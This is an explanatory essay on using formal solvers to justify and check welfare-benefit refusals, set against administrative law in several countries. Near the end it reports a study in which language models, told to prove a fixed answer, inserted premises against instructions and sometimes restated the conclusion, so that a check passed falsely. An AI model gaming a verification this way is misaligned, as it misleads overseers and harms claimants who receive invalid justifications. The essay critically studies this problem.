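The solver returns "unsat", and the minimal core contains all four statements. A letter based on it would tell her that she left her job without good cause. She knows that she left her job, and she disputes the rest. She needs to know why night shifts and a young child did not count, but the solver received only the value "false". That value could have several origins:

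- An official read her form and decided that she should have looked harder for childcare.
- A language model read it and classified her reason as a personal preference.
- Nobody read it, and the software treated good cause as absent because no one had confirmed it.

All three would produce the same core and the same letter.

The agency could formalize more of the rule. It might define good cause as a change of working hours that the recipient could not combine with caring for a child, provided that she first asked her employer to reconsider. The core could then show that the software has no record of such a request, and she could send a copy of her email. This would be an improvement, but some judgment would remain. Whether she "could not combine" the shifts with childcare depends on whether she should have paid a sitter half her wages. A fixed definition would also narrow the law by excluding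 good causes that nobody foresaw, such as threats from a supervisor.

The agency can at least identify the refusals that depend on a judgment. It would label each input that records one, then rerun the case with that input left open. Without Fact 2, the solver can assume that the recipient had good cause, so it returns "sat". The refusal therefore depended on the judgment, and the letter has to explain that judgment. If her income were also above the limit, the second run would still return "unsat", because the income rule would be enough for a refusal.

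### Notice and a hearing in the United States

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitled welfare recipients in New York City to a hearing before the city ended their payments. The city had to send a notice detailing its reasons and let recipients present their case orally and question witnesses against them. An impartial person then had to decide based on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons and evidence relied on, but did not have to write a full legal opinion.

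A notice that says only "no good cause" would probably fall short of this. The recipient couldn't tell whether the agency doubted her shifts had changed, believed she had childcare, or thought neither mattered, so she wouldn't know whether to bring her work schedule or her sister to the hearing. The hearing would also be pointless if the hearing officer merely ran the solver again with the same value for good cause.

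*Goldberg* does not apply in full to every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of error under the existing procedure, the likely value of further safeguards and the burden on the government. A solver reduces the risk that an official will misapply an income limit, but not the risk that the official will misjudge good cause. The Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection as people who already receive a benefit.

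*K.W. v. Armstrong* applied due process to a benefits formula. Idaho used a statistical tool to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many people's budgets fell. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order against the cuts because the state's notices did not adequately explain them. In 2016 the trial court held that the tool itself was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

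A derivation trace could have remedied much of the first problem by showing how each answer in a person's assessment affected her budget, so that she could spot a wrong answer. The second problem would have remained, because the formula would have been unreliable even if a solver had proved that Idaho followed it exactly in calculating every budget.

### The grounds a federal agency gave

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) generally requires a US federal agency that denies a written request in a proceeding to give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier one. When a denial rests on an income limit, citing the policy and the decisive fact would probably be enough. State agencies run many benefits programs, and they are bound by state law and due process rather than the APA.

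The APA also lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the road safety agency had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because it expected carmakers to install detachable belts, which would save few lives. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

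In the good-cause case, the agency reasons in two steps. It first considers the night shifts and the child and finds that she had no good cause, then bases the refusal on that finding. The solver proves the second step, which nobody disputes. *State Farm* would require an agency to explain the first step, which took place before the solver ran.

Courts consider when an agency gave its reasons as well as their quality, the subject of *State Farm*. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds on which the agency acted. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during a reorganization. It had relied on principles from earlier court decisions, but the Court found that these did not support the order. The government offered other grounds, which the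 Court refused to consider.

Suppose a federal agency refused the recipient because an official saw no good cause. She sues, and the agency's lawyers run the solver on her whole file and find that her income was also too high. The proof is valid, but under *Chenery* the court can't uphold the original refusal on that ground. The agency could make a new decision based on her income, which she could also challenge. The Securities and Exchange Commission did much the same when it reached its original result again for different reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the court confirmed that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but must make a new decision to rely on new ones.

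The lawyers would be in a better position if the solver had tested the income rule before the refusal and the agency had listed both grounds in its letter. A public authority therefore has a strong reason to list every failed rule at the outset. If it reports only one minimal core and a court rejects that ground, it may have to start again, even if the solver could have found others.

An agency can also give a timely reason that is false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said he had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before him could support adding the question,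 but it sent the decision back because the reason he gave "seems to have been contrived".

The census case is the clearest rejection in US administrative law of a reason that is sound but not faithful. It is also exceptional, because courts normally presume that officials act in good faith and look into their mental processes only on a strong showing of bad faith. The challengers in that case had emails and testimony. A benefit recipient would seldom have either, but software may leave better evidence than officials do. If a log shows that an AI agent drafted the refusal on Monday and the agency first ran the solver on Thursday, the solver's proof can't have been the reason for the refusal.

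### The European duty to give reasons

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". It binds EU institutions and agencies. National authorities have similar duties under national law and, when they apply EU law, under its general principles.

Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 2*, together with experts from other countries, considered how these duties would apply to an invented refusal. A Ms Tramp asks a local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps at a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority refuses because a licence would be "contrary to the public interest". In court, it offers reasons that a person has since written. The experts expected different results in different legal systems:

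| Legal system | What happens to reasons first given in court |
|---|---|
| EU institutions | The court would probably reject them and annul the refusal |
| Germany | The authority may add only the considerations that actually led to the refusal |
| Italy | An explanatory note can be legitimate, but a court may still annul the refusal, especially if the reasons differ from the original ones |
| Netherlands | The court may annul the refusal but keep its effects in force if the new reasons are good enough |
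| United Kingdom | The authority may be able to clarify its original reasons, but normally not change them |
| China | The court would not accept human reasons for a decision that AI made alone |

The EU courts are strict because people need reasons early enough to decide whether to sue. An EU body does not have to set out every fact and legal point, but the expert on EU law thought that merely citing an unintelligible AI opinion would still not be enough.

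The German rule fits solver output best because it separates an authority's true reasons from a justification it works out later. A core from the original check could count as a true reason, but not one from a new check on new grounds. Dutch courts are more lenient and might annul a refusal for lack of reasons but let its effects stand because of a later proof.

Dutch law also addresses the value of "good cause" more directly than a core does. An authority that uses software must disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind a decision, particularly the inputs it enters for the individual case, such as "no good cause". Germany limits the problem by prohibiting fully automated decisions where the authority has discretion or a margin of assessment.

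In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered rule-based software in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). Under an EU directive, national authorities screen airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime, partly by comparing their data with "pre-determined criteria". The court held that this wording excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. It was also concerned that it might be impossible to tell why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy.

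A solver with fixed rules would meet this requirement, but fixed rules can still flag the wrong people. The court noted that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been matched incorrectly. An official must review each match individually, and authorities may not make a decision that harms a passenger solely because of the automated result.

The ruling also requires explanation in two stages. In the first, authorities must let passengers understand how the criteria and the program work, so that passengers can decide whether to go to court, but authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves. If a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security prevents it. A minimal core would often disclose a criterion, so an authority might withhold the core at the first stage and have to produce it at the second.

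### The Italian teacher assignments

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, considered rule-based software in two rulings about schoolteachers. The first, *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019), concerned an algorithm used in a 2015 national hiring plan. It had given teachers posts far from home, at school levels and in subject groups where they had never worked. A few weeks later, lower-ranked colleagues received posts in their own provinces. Nobody could explain to the teachers how the algorithm worked.

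The Consiglio di Stato encouraged authorities to automate procedures that sort many applications by objective criteria, because software is fast and excludes an official's negligence or malice. Filodiritto's *Law and Policy of the Media in a Comparative Perspective* treats this ruling and later ones as a reversal of more hostile case law. The court still regarded the algorithm as an administrative rule made by people, so it had to meet the same standards as any other rule. People must be able to find out who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data it uses.

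The authority also has to explain the technical formula by translating it into the underlying legal rule, so that citizens and judges can read it. This translation reverses the formalization, and it would be much easier if each formula were linked to its source sentence, as in AUTOCEDAR. The ministry had provided no such explanation, and the court held that being unable to understand the assignments was enough to invalidate the procedure.

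The Consiglio di Stato decided a similar dispute about transfers in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). An algorithm had moved teachers to distant provinces even though the provinces they preferred had vacancies. The ministry argued that the algorithm simply put its own directives in mathematical form. The judges answered that the ministry had only assumed the algorithm's operations matched the law, when an authority must always prove this and explain it in technical terms.

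That answer applies to every system that relies on a solver, because the solver's proof covers only the formulas. In the first case, a simple test might have exposed the mismatch between the formalization and the 2015 law, which required the ministry to go through the provinces in each teacher's order of preference. The results appeared to conflict with this requirement.

The two rulings differ on discretion. In April the court held that software has no discretion, so officials must exercise theirs when they design it. The algorithm has to provide a definite solution for every case, however improbable. An agency that took this literally would have to list every good cause in advance. In December the court saw no reason in principle to exclude discretionary decisions from automation, but it required that the responsible authority be able to check the result and that a person be able to confirm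 or overturn it.

The December approach suits decisions about good cause better, since nobody can foresee every reason for leaving a job. It also depends on a person actually checking the results. If officials approve every result unread, nobody has exercised discretion, either in advance or in the individual case.

### France's duty to explain algorithms

French authorities use algorithms to calculate family allowances, determine unemployment benefits and allocate university places, according to Lanna (2026), in *France*. They build most of these systems themselves. An authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must mention this in the decision. On request, it must also provide the four kinds of information listed in the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), in an intelligible form and without revealing legally protected secrets. A solver-based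 system could supply most of them:

| What the authority must provide | Where it could come from |
|---|---|
| How far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision | A log that separates the solver's check from what people and AI agents did |
| The data used and their sources | A derivation trace that records sources |
| The parameters and any weights, as applied to the person | The formulas and the values from the file |
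| The operations carried out | A derivation trace |

As under the GDPR, a minimal core alone would not be enough. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) notes that the French rules require disclosure of every parameter and weight, not just the main ones. The rules also apply when a person makes the final decision. The benefit recipient could therefore ask where the value "no good cause" came from, even if an official had signed the refusal.

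Stricter rules apply if the algorithm is the only basis for a decision. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), upheld a law that allowed such decisions more widely. The challengers argued that authorities would give up their power to assess individual situations. They also feared that, with self-learning software, officials would not know which rules had actually produced a decision. The court disagreed because the law lets authorities apply only rules and criteria that they have defined in advance. It also relied on these conditions:

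- The decision must mention the algorithm, and the authority must disclose its main features on request. If secrecy prevents this, the algorithm can't be the only basis.
- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which may not rely exclusively on the algorithm when it decides the appeal.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it applied the algorithm to her. That phrase came from Forteza's *Amendement n° CL237* (2018). The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that an authority cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

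An income limit encoded in a solver would easily pass these tests, but a good-cause rule might not. If the recipient had left the warehouse because of a back injury, the software would need health data, so full automation would be unlawful. If she had left because of night shifts, the agency might use a language model to judge whether she had good cause. The model would not necessarily revise its own rules, so the prohibition on systems that do might not apply. But the agency could hardly define the model's criteria in advance or explain in detail how it had assessed her.

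The Senate's law committee had adopted a text that would have dealt with this directly. *Amendement n° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018) proposed limiting full automation to the strict application of rules to facts whose legal classification somebody had already settled by other means. The software could then have applied the consequences of "no good cause", but it could not have decided that night shifts fell outside the term. Parliament dropped this condition from the final law. It would have been a good rule for solvers because it separates what they can prove from what must be supplied as input.

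### How the French duty works in practice

Guidance from Etalab (2020), then the French government's data office, explains that since July 2020 a fully automated decision is void if it does not mention the algorithm. The government's *Amendement n° 10* (2018), submitted to the Assemblée nationale, noted that the duty to mention an algorithm also covers partly automated decisions, but the law does not expressly make those void if they omit it.

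Most disputes fall into that gap. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) examined 163 court decisions from June 2022 to August 2024 that cited the duty. Only one accepted the argument that the authority had failed to mention an algorithm. Almost all the cases concerned social benefits, and most came from people whom an authority had ordered to repay money. These claimants suspected that a risk score had singled them out for a check. The courts usually replied that the score had only triggered the check and that an official had made the decision.

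Five decisions even faulted claimants for not proving that the authority had used an algorithm, although only the authority could know. Despite the number of cases, these results are limited evidence about French courts in general, because one lawyer acted in 90% of them and claimants almost never took them further. But Ducros and colleagues also used their own rights to request information about 14 algorithms in 2023. They received six answers on the substance, and only one organization disclosed anything.

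An agency could use the same reasoning to avoid the duty in the good-cause case, by saying that an official had decided about good cause and the solver had merely applied the result. That would be a fair description if the official had read the form, but not if the official had just clicked to accept a language model's suggestion of "no good cause". France's human rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2025), has questioned how substantial human involvement is in decisions that authorities call partly automated.

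### Whether reasons need a human reasoner

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, argues that officials often have a non-delegable duty to think about a case. For many decisions, a person should write the reasons in response to the applicant's arguments. An official's signature on machine-produced reasons is not enough.

His main example is Nevada's plan to use a Google AI service in appeals about unemployment benefits. The system reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends a ruling. A human referee reviews the ruling and either signs it or revises it, and the department investigates any revision. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. But agreeing is much less work than disagreeing, and nobody can weigh a disputed hearing in five minutes. Experts also warned that a court can't replace the referee's view of the facts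 with its own, so a ruling signed carelessly might be hard to undo.

A defender of the plan could compare the AI to a clerk who drafts rulings for a judge. Pasquale answers that a clerk reasons about a world he or she has experienced, while a language model only predicts words. This is the weaker part of his case because it depends on what AI systems can do, and models now produce sound legal and mathematical reasoning that most people would not have expected from a word predictor a few years ago.

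In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider submissions from Aboriginal women about a proposed bridge, but he relied on a summary that other people had prepared. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to what the women had written. The quality of the summary did not matter, because Parliament had given the task to the minister and he had not done it. By the same logic, even a perfect solver could not consider a case on an official's behalf.

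The reply to Pasquale is that a person has already done the thinking when an authority writes a rule. The Consiglio di Stato placed officials' discretion at the design stage, and the Conseil constitutionnel found that an authority does not give up its power by applying criteria set in advance. Encoded rules also bind officials. A clerk who dislikes a claimant can write a thoughtful paragraph about why her case fails, but cannot change an income limit in a program that the clerk does not control. The formal reason also gives the ground of decision in a form that others can test, whereas a human can give a contrived reason, as the census case shows.

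Requiring human thought for a decision can harm the person affected. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. A majority of the court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The letter therefore did not bind the tax office.

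Each side is persuasive about a different kind of decision, so they disagree less than they seem to. Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes cases, such as a fishing licence, if the applicant can appeal to a person. An income limit may involve high stakes, but applying it requires no judgment once the income is known. A human-written paragraph would add little to "your income was $2,300 and the limit is $2,000". No one can fully work out in advance what counts as "good cause". The rule-makers chose an open term so that someone would later consider circumstances they had not foreseen. British and Australian courts can also set aside a decision if an official followed a fixed policy, or a program, without exercising the discretion the law gave them.

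In 2022 a court in Tallinn, Estonia, accepted a similar division of labour between officials and software that checked notifications from forest owners against fixed rules. The software could not exercise discretion and passed problem cases to an official, according to the Estonian expert in Zußner and Wang's comparison. The court said that it would have ruled for the complainants if the software had failed to recognize a case that needed an official.

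A benefits agency could build the same division into its gate. The gate would reject the value "no good cause" unless a named official had entered it, along with the facts they accepted, the evidence for those facts and an answer to each point on the recipient's form. The letter could then include the official's reasons next to the solver's core. The gate could check that the official had filled in every field, but not that they had thought about the answers, since they could use a language model to fill in all the fields within seconds.

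## Checking or building a justification after the decision

An agency can also run a solver after making a decision, either to check whether the reason in its letter agrees with the law or to search for a reason that supports the outcome. Both uses produce a formal result with a legal citation. But only the check can reveal an error in the letter, because the search stops only when it finds a supporting reason.

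### Fifty CalFresh appeals

A 2026 study tried the first approach on CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-assistance program SNAP. The researchers split the state's eligibility manual into provisions, and OpenAI's o1 model translated each one into a formula that kept its section number. The model also translated the agency's stated reason, and the facts came from records of appeal hearings. Z3 then tested whether the rules, facts, reason and outcome could all be true together. The reason failed if they could not, although the decision might still be right.

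The main results cover 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The researchers paired each case with a version in which they reversed the outcome but kept the reason, such as an approval given because income is too high. The solver should pass the originals and reject the reversed versions. Its overall accuracy was 0.977. Student status was the only category with errors, with an accuracy of 0.90.

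When the solver rejected a reversed case, its unsat core was supposed to identify the provision behind the original reason. The researchers measured this with an F1 score, which is high only if the core includes the right provision and few others. The scores were 0.51 for income, 0.64 for student status, 0.72 for resources, 0.79 for residency and 0.83 for citizenship. The right provision was consistently in the core, so extra provisions probably explain most of the shortfall. If the right provision was there every time, the income score means only about one in three of the provisions named was right. Some of the extras may appear because Z3 does not minimize cores by default.

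The reversed cases were also easy to reject, since approving benefits because income is too high makes no sense under any version of the rules. A bad notice from a real agency usually states the outcome the agency intended but gives a vague, mistaken or irrelevant reason. The accuracy figure doesn't cover notices like that.

### A notice that passed

The study follows one case in detail. In June 2020 San Diego County told a man who lived alone that his benefits would stop because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He worked 14 hours a week at Target for $12 an hour and received $900 in unemployment benefits every two weeks. The county converted both to monthly amounts:

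$728.11 in wages + $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits = $2,678.41

The hearing record gives two income limits for one person, $1,354 ordinarily and $2,082 for people with a status called modified categorical eligibility. His income was above both. The researchers gave the solver the higher limit, while the county's calculation listed the lower one. The notice passed the check even though the text quoted in the study mentioned neither limit and did not state his income.

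At the hearing, the man accepted the amounts but said he had been told that his unemployment benefits would not count. Without them, his income would have been $728.11, well below both limits, so the outcome depended on whether they counted. The regulations do count them, and he lost. But he could not have learned from the quoted notice that these benefits had decided the outcome.

The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 273.13 Notice of adverse action*, requires the agency to explain its reason "in easily understandable language". In *Ortiz v. Eichler*, a federal court in Delaware held that due process requires more when a decision rests on a calculation. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1993) later quoted a passage from the ruling that requires the agency to set out the calculation, including the money it thinks the person has and the relevant limits. The ruling does not bind California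 courts, but if the county sent only the quoted sentence, the notice would fail the *Ortiz* standard, even though the researchers treat a reason that passes their check as legally admissible.

### Consistent with the law, or required by it

The check was so easy to pass because it tests only whether the stated reason is consistent with the law. Suppose the county had written that the man's benefits would stop because he worked in a shop. That reason is absurd, but it does not contradict the law, because no rule guarantees benefits to shop workers. Like the refund rule, which never required a refund, the income and residency rules printed in the study give only the conditions that make someone ineligible, so they can never contradict a termination.

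A better test is entailment, which works like the refund proof. The solver receives the rules, the facts and the opposite outcome, and should return "unsat". At an income of $2,678.41, the man cannot stay eligible without breaking the income rule, so the termination follows. If he had earned $1,800 and the higher limit applied, the solver would return "sat" and a counterexample, which is a situation in which he keeps his benefits and every rule is satisfied. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses such counterexamples to repair claims that fail the same test.

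Running the solver on the whole file tests the outcome but not the reason. At $2,678.41, the termination follows from the file even if the letter gives his job in a shop as the reason. To test the reason, the agency has to run the solver again with only the rule and facts that the letter cites.

| Actual income | Reason in the letter | Consistent with the rules? | Does the outcome follow from the whole file? | Does it follow from the stated reason? |
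|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,678.41 | Income is $2,678.41 and the limit is $2,082 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $2,678.41 | He works in a shop | Yes | Yes | No |
| $1,800 | He works in a shop | Yes | No | No |

The San Diego notice could also have failed the last test, but only if the test counted only figures as facts. The notice gives no income or limit, so the solver can choose an income below the limit, which keeps him eligible. If the designer also counts "income exceeds the limit" as a fact, the notice passes, because that phrase already states the result of the calculation.

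An "unsat" can also mean that the rules and facts contradict each other, in which case every outcome seems to follow. One of the printed CalFresh formulas could cause this. Under the manual, a student must meet at least one exemption to be eligible, but the formula leaves out eligibility and states only that every student applicant has an exemption. For a student without an exemption, the formula contradicts the file. The solver would then "prove" that she is ineligible, and would also "prove" that she is eligible if that were tested.

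Wang and colleagues guarded against this in their contract tests by rejecting any code with contradictory premises. Testing both outcomes, as *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) does, also works. If neither outcome is possible, the rules and facts are contradictory. If both are possible, the case is unsettled, like a "satisfiable" result from Amazon's checks.

Some designs treat an unsettled case as a refusal. *ATA* (2025) describes an insurance-claims agent that tries to prove that a customer is covered and, if the proof fails, decides that she isn't. An insurer may be entitled to refuse an unsubstantiated claim, but its letter should then say that it could not establish cover, because the solver has not shown that the policy excludes her.

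Even when the entailment test is used correctly, its result depends on the encoded rules. The CalFresh income formula has no exception for households with an elderly or disabled member, although the hearing decision mentions one. The test would therefore prove that a 70-year-old with the same income was ineligible under the gross income limit, even though that limit would not apply to her.

The researchers acknowledge that their formulas don't capture discretion or open-ended standards, and that errors in translating a notice carry through to the result. They also acknowledge that the cases they chose each depended on one provision, while real cases often involve several, and that no agency has used the system in its work.

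They also warn that cores are not unique, so a core may not identify the one law that an explanation violated. In the San Diego case, for example, the model translated the notice and the income provision into the same formula. With the outcome reversed, either copy is enough to contradict the approval, so one minimal core contains the provision and another contains only the county's own statement.

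### A loop that always finds the violation

*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, the Taiwanese study of financial regulation, uses the entailment test. It covers 87 cases in which Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission had already imposed a penalty. For each case, a language model encodes the law and the facts, and Z3 checks whether they are consistent with there being no penalty. If Z3 returns "unsat", they are inconsistent, so a penalty follows. Human reviewers judged the model's first version of the code correct in 75 of the 87 cases (86.2%).

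In one case, an insurer's own capital was 111% of its risk capital, which put it in the third of four capital levels. It had submitted an improvement plan but had not carried it out. The core contained the capital level, the penalty conditions and the measures required at that level, and referred to Articles 143-4 and 143-6 of the Insurance Act. An agency could use this in a letter far more easily than a list of risk factors. The system then found that the smallest change to the facts that would remove the penalty was for the insurer to carry out the plan.

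That advice may be incomplete. At the third level, the encoded law also requires the insurer to remove a person and to have certain assets approved. The listed facts mention neither, and the system leaves unmentioned facts open, so the solver can assume the insurer had done both. If it hadn't, carrying out the plan would not be enough. To be usable, the advice would have to list every fact the solver assumed.

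The study reports that the solver restored compliance with 100% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for a language model alone. However, the study measured accuracy against the solver's own results, so the solver's perfect score was almost guaranteed.

The more serious problem is the loop that rewrites the formulas after every "sat" until the solver returns "unsat". It suits research on known violations, because formulas that miss a breach the regulator has already found are probably incomplete, and people reviewed the code. But since every case ended in a penalty, the study can't show whether the same process would also report violations by companies that had complied with the law.

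Suppose an agency used such a loop to write its reasons after terminating a woman's benefits. Her income is $1,800 and she is entitled to the higher CalFresh limit, so the termination is a mistake. The first encoding uses the $2,082 limit, and the solver returns "sat". The loop treats this as a fault in the formulas and prompts the model for another version. The second version uses $1,354, also a real limit for a household of one, and the solver returns "unsat". The loop has now discarded the first result, which was the only sign that the agency was wrong. The agency's letter can cite a real limit, her correct income and the right section of the manual, since both limits fall under the same section, and it can even include a valid proof.

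The solver can't prevent this. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formal checking of legal reasoning, points out that Z3's "unsat" is reliable for linear arithmetic of this kind. But Z3 checks only the formula it is given, so it can't detect that the formula contains the wrong limit.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested how language models behave when they have to prove a fixed answer. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both models from 2025. When a model was told which answer to prove but allowed to report failure, it usually reported failure rather than force a proof of a wrong answer. The results were worse when the model first translated the problem and then, in a separate step, had to prove the conclusion from that fixed translation. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, despite instructions not to change the premises,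 and tended to do so after failed attempts. Of the 105 additions analysed, 59 stated the conclusion as a premise.

Comparing the two steps revealed GPT-5's additions, but DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to find because it made them in the first translation. In one problem, it translated a statement about medals won in Tokyo as the statement about the last Olympics that it had to prove.

These were logic exercises, so the rates are weak evidence about benefits letters, and newer models may do better. But the Taiwanese loop has the feature that seems most dangerous, repeated attempts at a fixed result with no option to report failure. Kim and colleagues also used a test that an auditor could copy. They ran each problem in both directions, since a faithful translation should support at most one answer. If a loop can justify both terminating and continuing the woman's benefits, neither justification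 has any value.

Developers can still use known outcomes to improve their rules. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a system that tests its encoding of criminal law on past cases. If the rules are too strict to fit a case, the developers add an exception, and if the rules are too weak to give the expected result, they refine them. Unlike a justification built for one decision, the same rules have to work for every case. An agency could do this with old appeals, including ones that claimants won, and then fix the rules before running them on new files. Success in a single case proves little because, as Vernie and Grabmair warn, an incorrect formalization can still give the right outcome.

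### Screening notices and preparing appeals

Checking a notice is most useful before the agency sends it. Los Angeles County DPSS's *63-504.2 Notices of Action* (2018) acknowledges that the state's computer system generates some CalFresh notices with inaccurate wording. Staff must suppress these and write replacements by hand. A solver could hold back any notice whose stated rule and figures don't lead to the outcome, and a simpler program could check that the notice mentions the right to a hearing.

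The agency's response to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. Staff can add missing figures to a notice, but if the stated ground doesn't support the termination, they need to reconsider the termination itself. Asking the software for another ground to support the same termination would turn the check into a way of building a justification after the decision. If the agency finds a different ground that applies, it can make a new decision on that ground, as *Chenery* would require a US federal agency to do if its original reason failed in court.

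Screening has to check a reason's detail as well as its logic. For notices about overpaid benefits, the California Department of Social Services' *All County Letter 11-26* (2011) requires enough information for the household to understand whether the action is correct. According to CalFresh Guide's *Written notice required*, a notice about missing documents must list each one. A notice containing only the reason "you did not provide verification" could pass an entailment test and still break that rule.

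A claimant or her lawyer can use the same tools to prepare an appeal. It doesn't matter that the analysis comes after the decision, because they want to know which facts would change the result, not to report why the agency acted. The San Diego man's lawyer could have run the test with and without his unemployment benefits and seen that the termination depended entirely on whether they counted. The lawyer could then have checked the regulation and seen that the argument against counting them was weak. That would have been useful to know before the hearing, because the man kept receiving the disputed benefits while he waited and risked having to repay them.

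The lawyer should also check the notice separately from the decision. According to the CalFresh Guide, benefits should be restored when a termination notice was inadequate. If the county sent the recipient only the one sentence, his best argument may have been that the notice omitted the figures, even though the solver could prove that his income was too high.
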